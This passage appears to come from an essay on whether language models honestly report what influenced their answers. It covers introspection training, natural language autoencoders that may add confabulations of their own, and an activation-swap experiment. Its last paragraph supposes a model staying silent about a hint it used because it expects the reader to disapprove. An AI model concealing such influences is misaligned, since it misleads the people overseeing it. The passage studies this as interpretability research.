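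If people fail to report an influence because they weren't attending to it, training might help. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes training people to attend to their own mental processes, then checking whether their reports fit the objective evidence better. If a model's reports improved after similar training, that would suggest it had lacked the skill before, as long as the training hadn't also rewarded openness. If it had, the model might only have become more likely to disclose what it could already report.

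**Indirect measures.** Researchers can examine a model's activations, much as they can watch a person's pupils. Šekrst and Geld discuss one recent method, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. One copy of a model turns an activation into a short English description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

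Šekrst and Geld object that a description can succeed at this without being true. They imagine a description in which an activation responds to words like "sorry" and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" may be enough for the other copy, so the part about softening bad news could be false without making the description fail. A tool meant to check a model's explanations may therefore add confabulations of its own.

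Researchers prefer tests in which they change something inside the model. In one, a model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California. The model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which should not have happened if the feature had not represented the state.

Finding a hint among a model's activations would not show that the model also represents the hint's influence on its answer, just as wider pupils did not prove that people knew about a swap. An internal state that represents the reader's likely disapproval would be stronger evidence. If suppressing that state left the answer unchanged but made the model start mentioning the hint, ignorance would no longer be a good explanation for its earlier silence.
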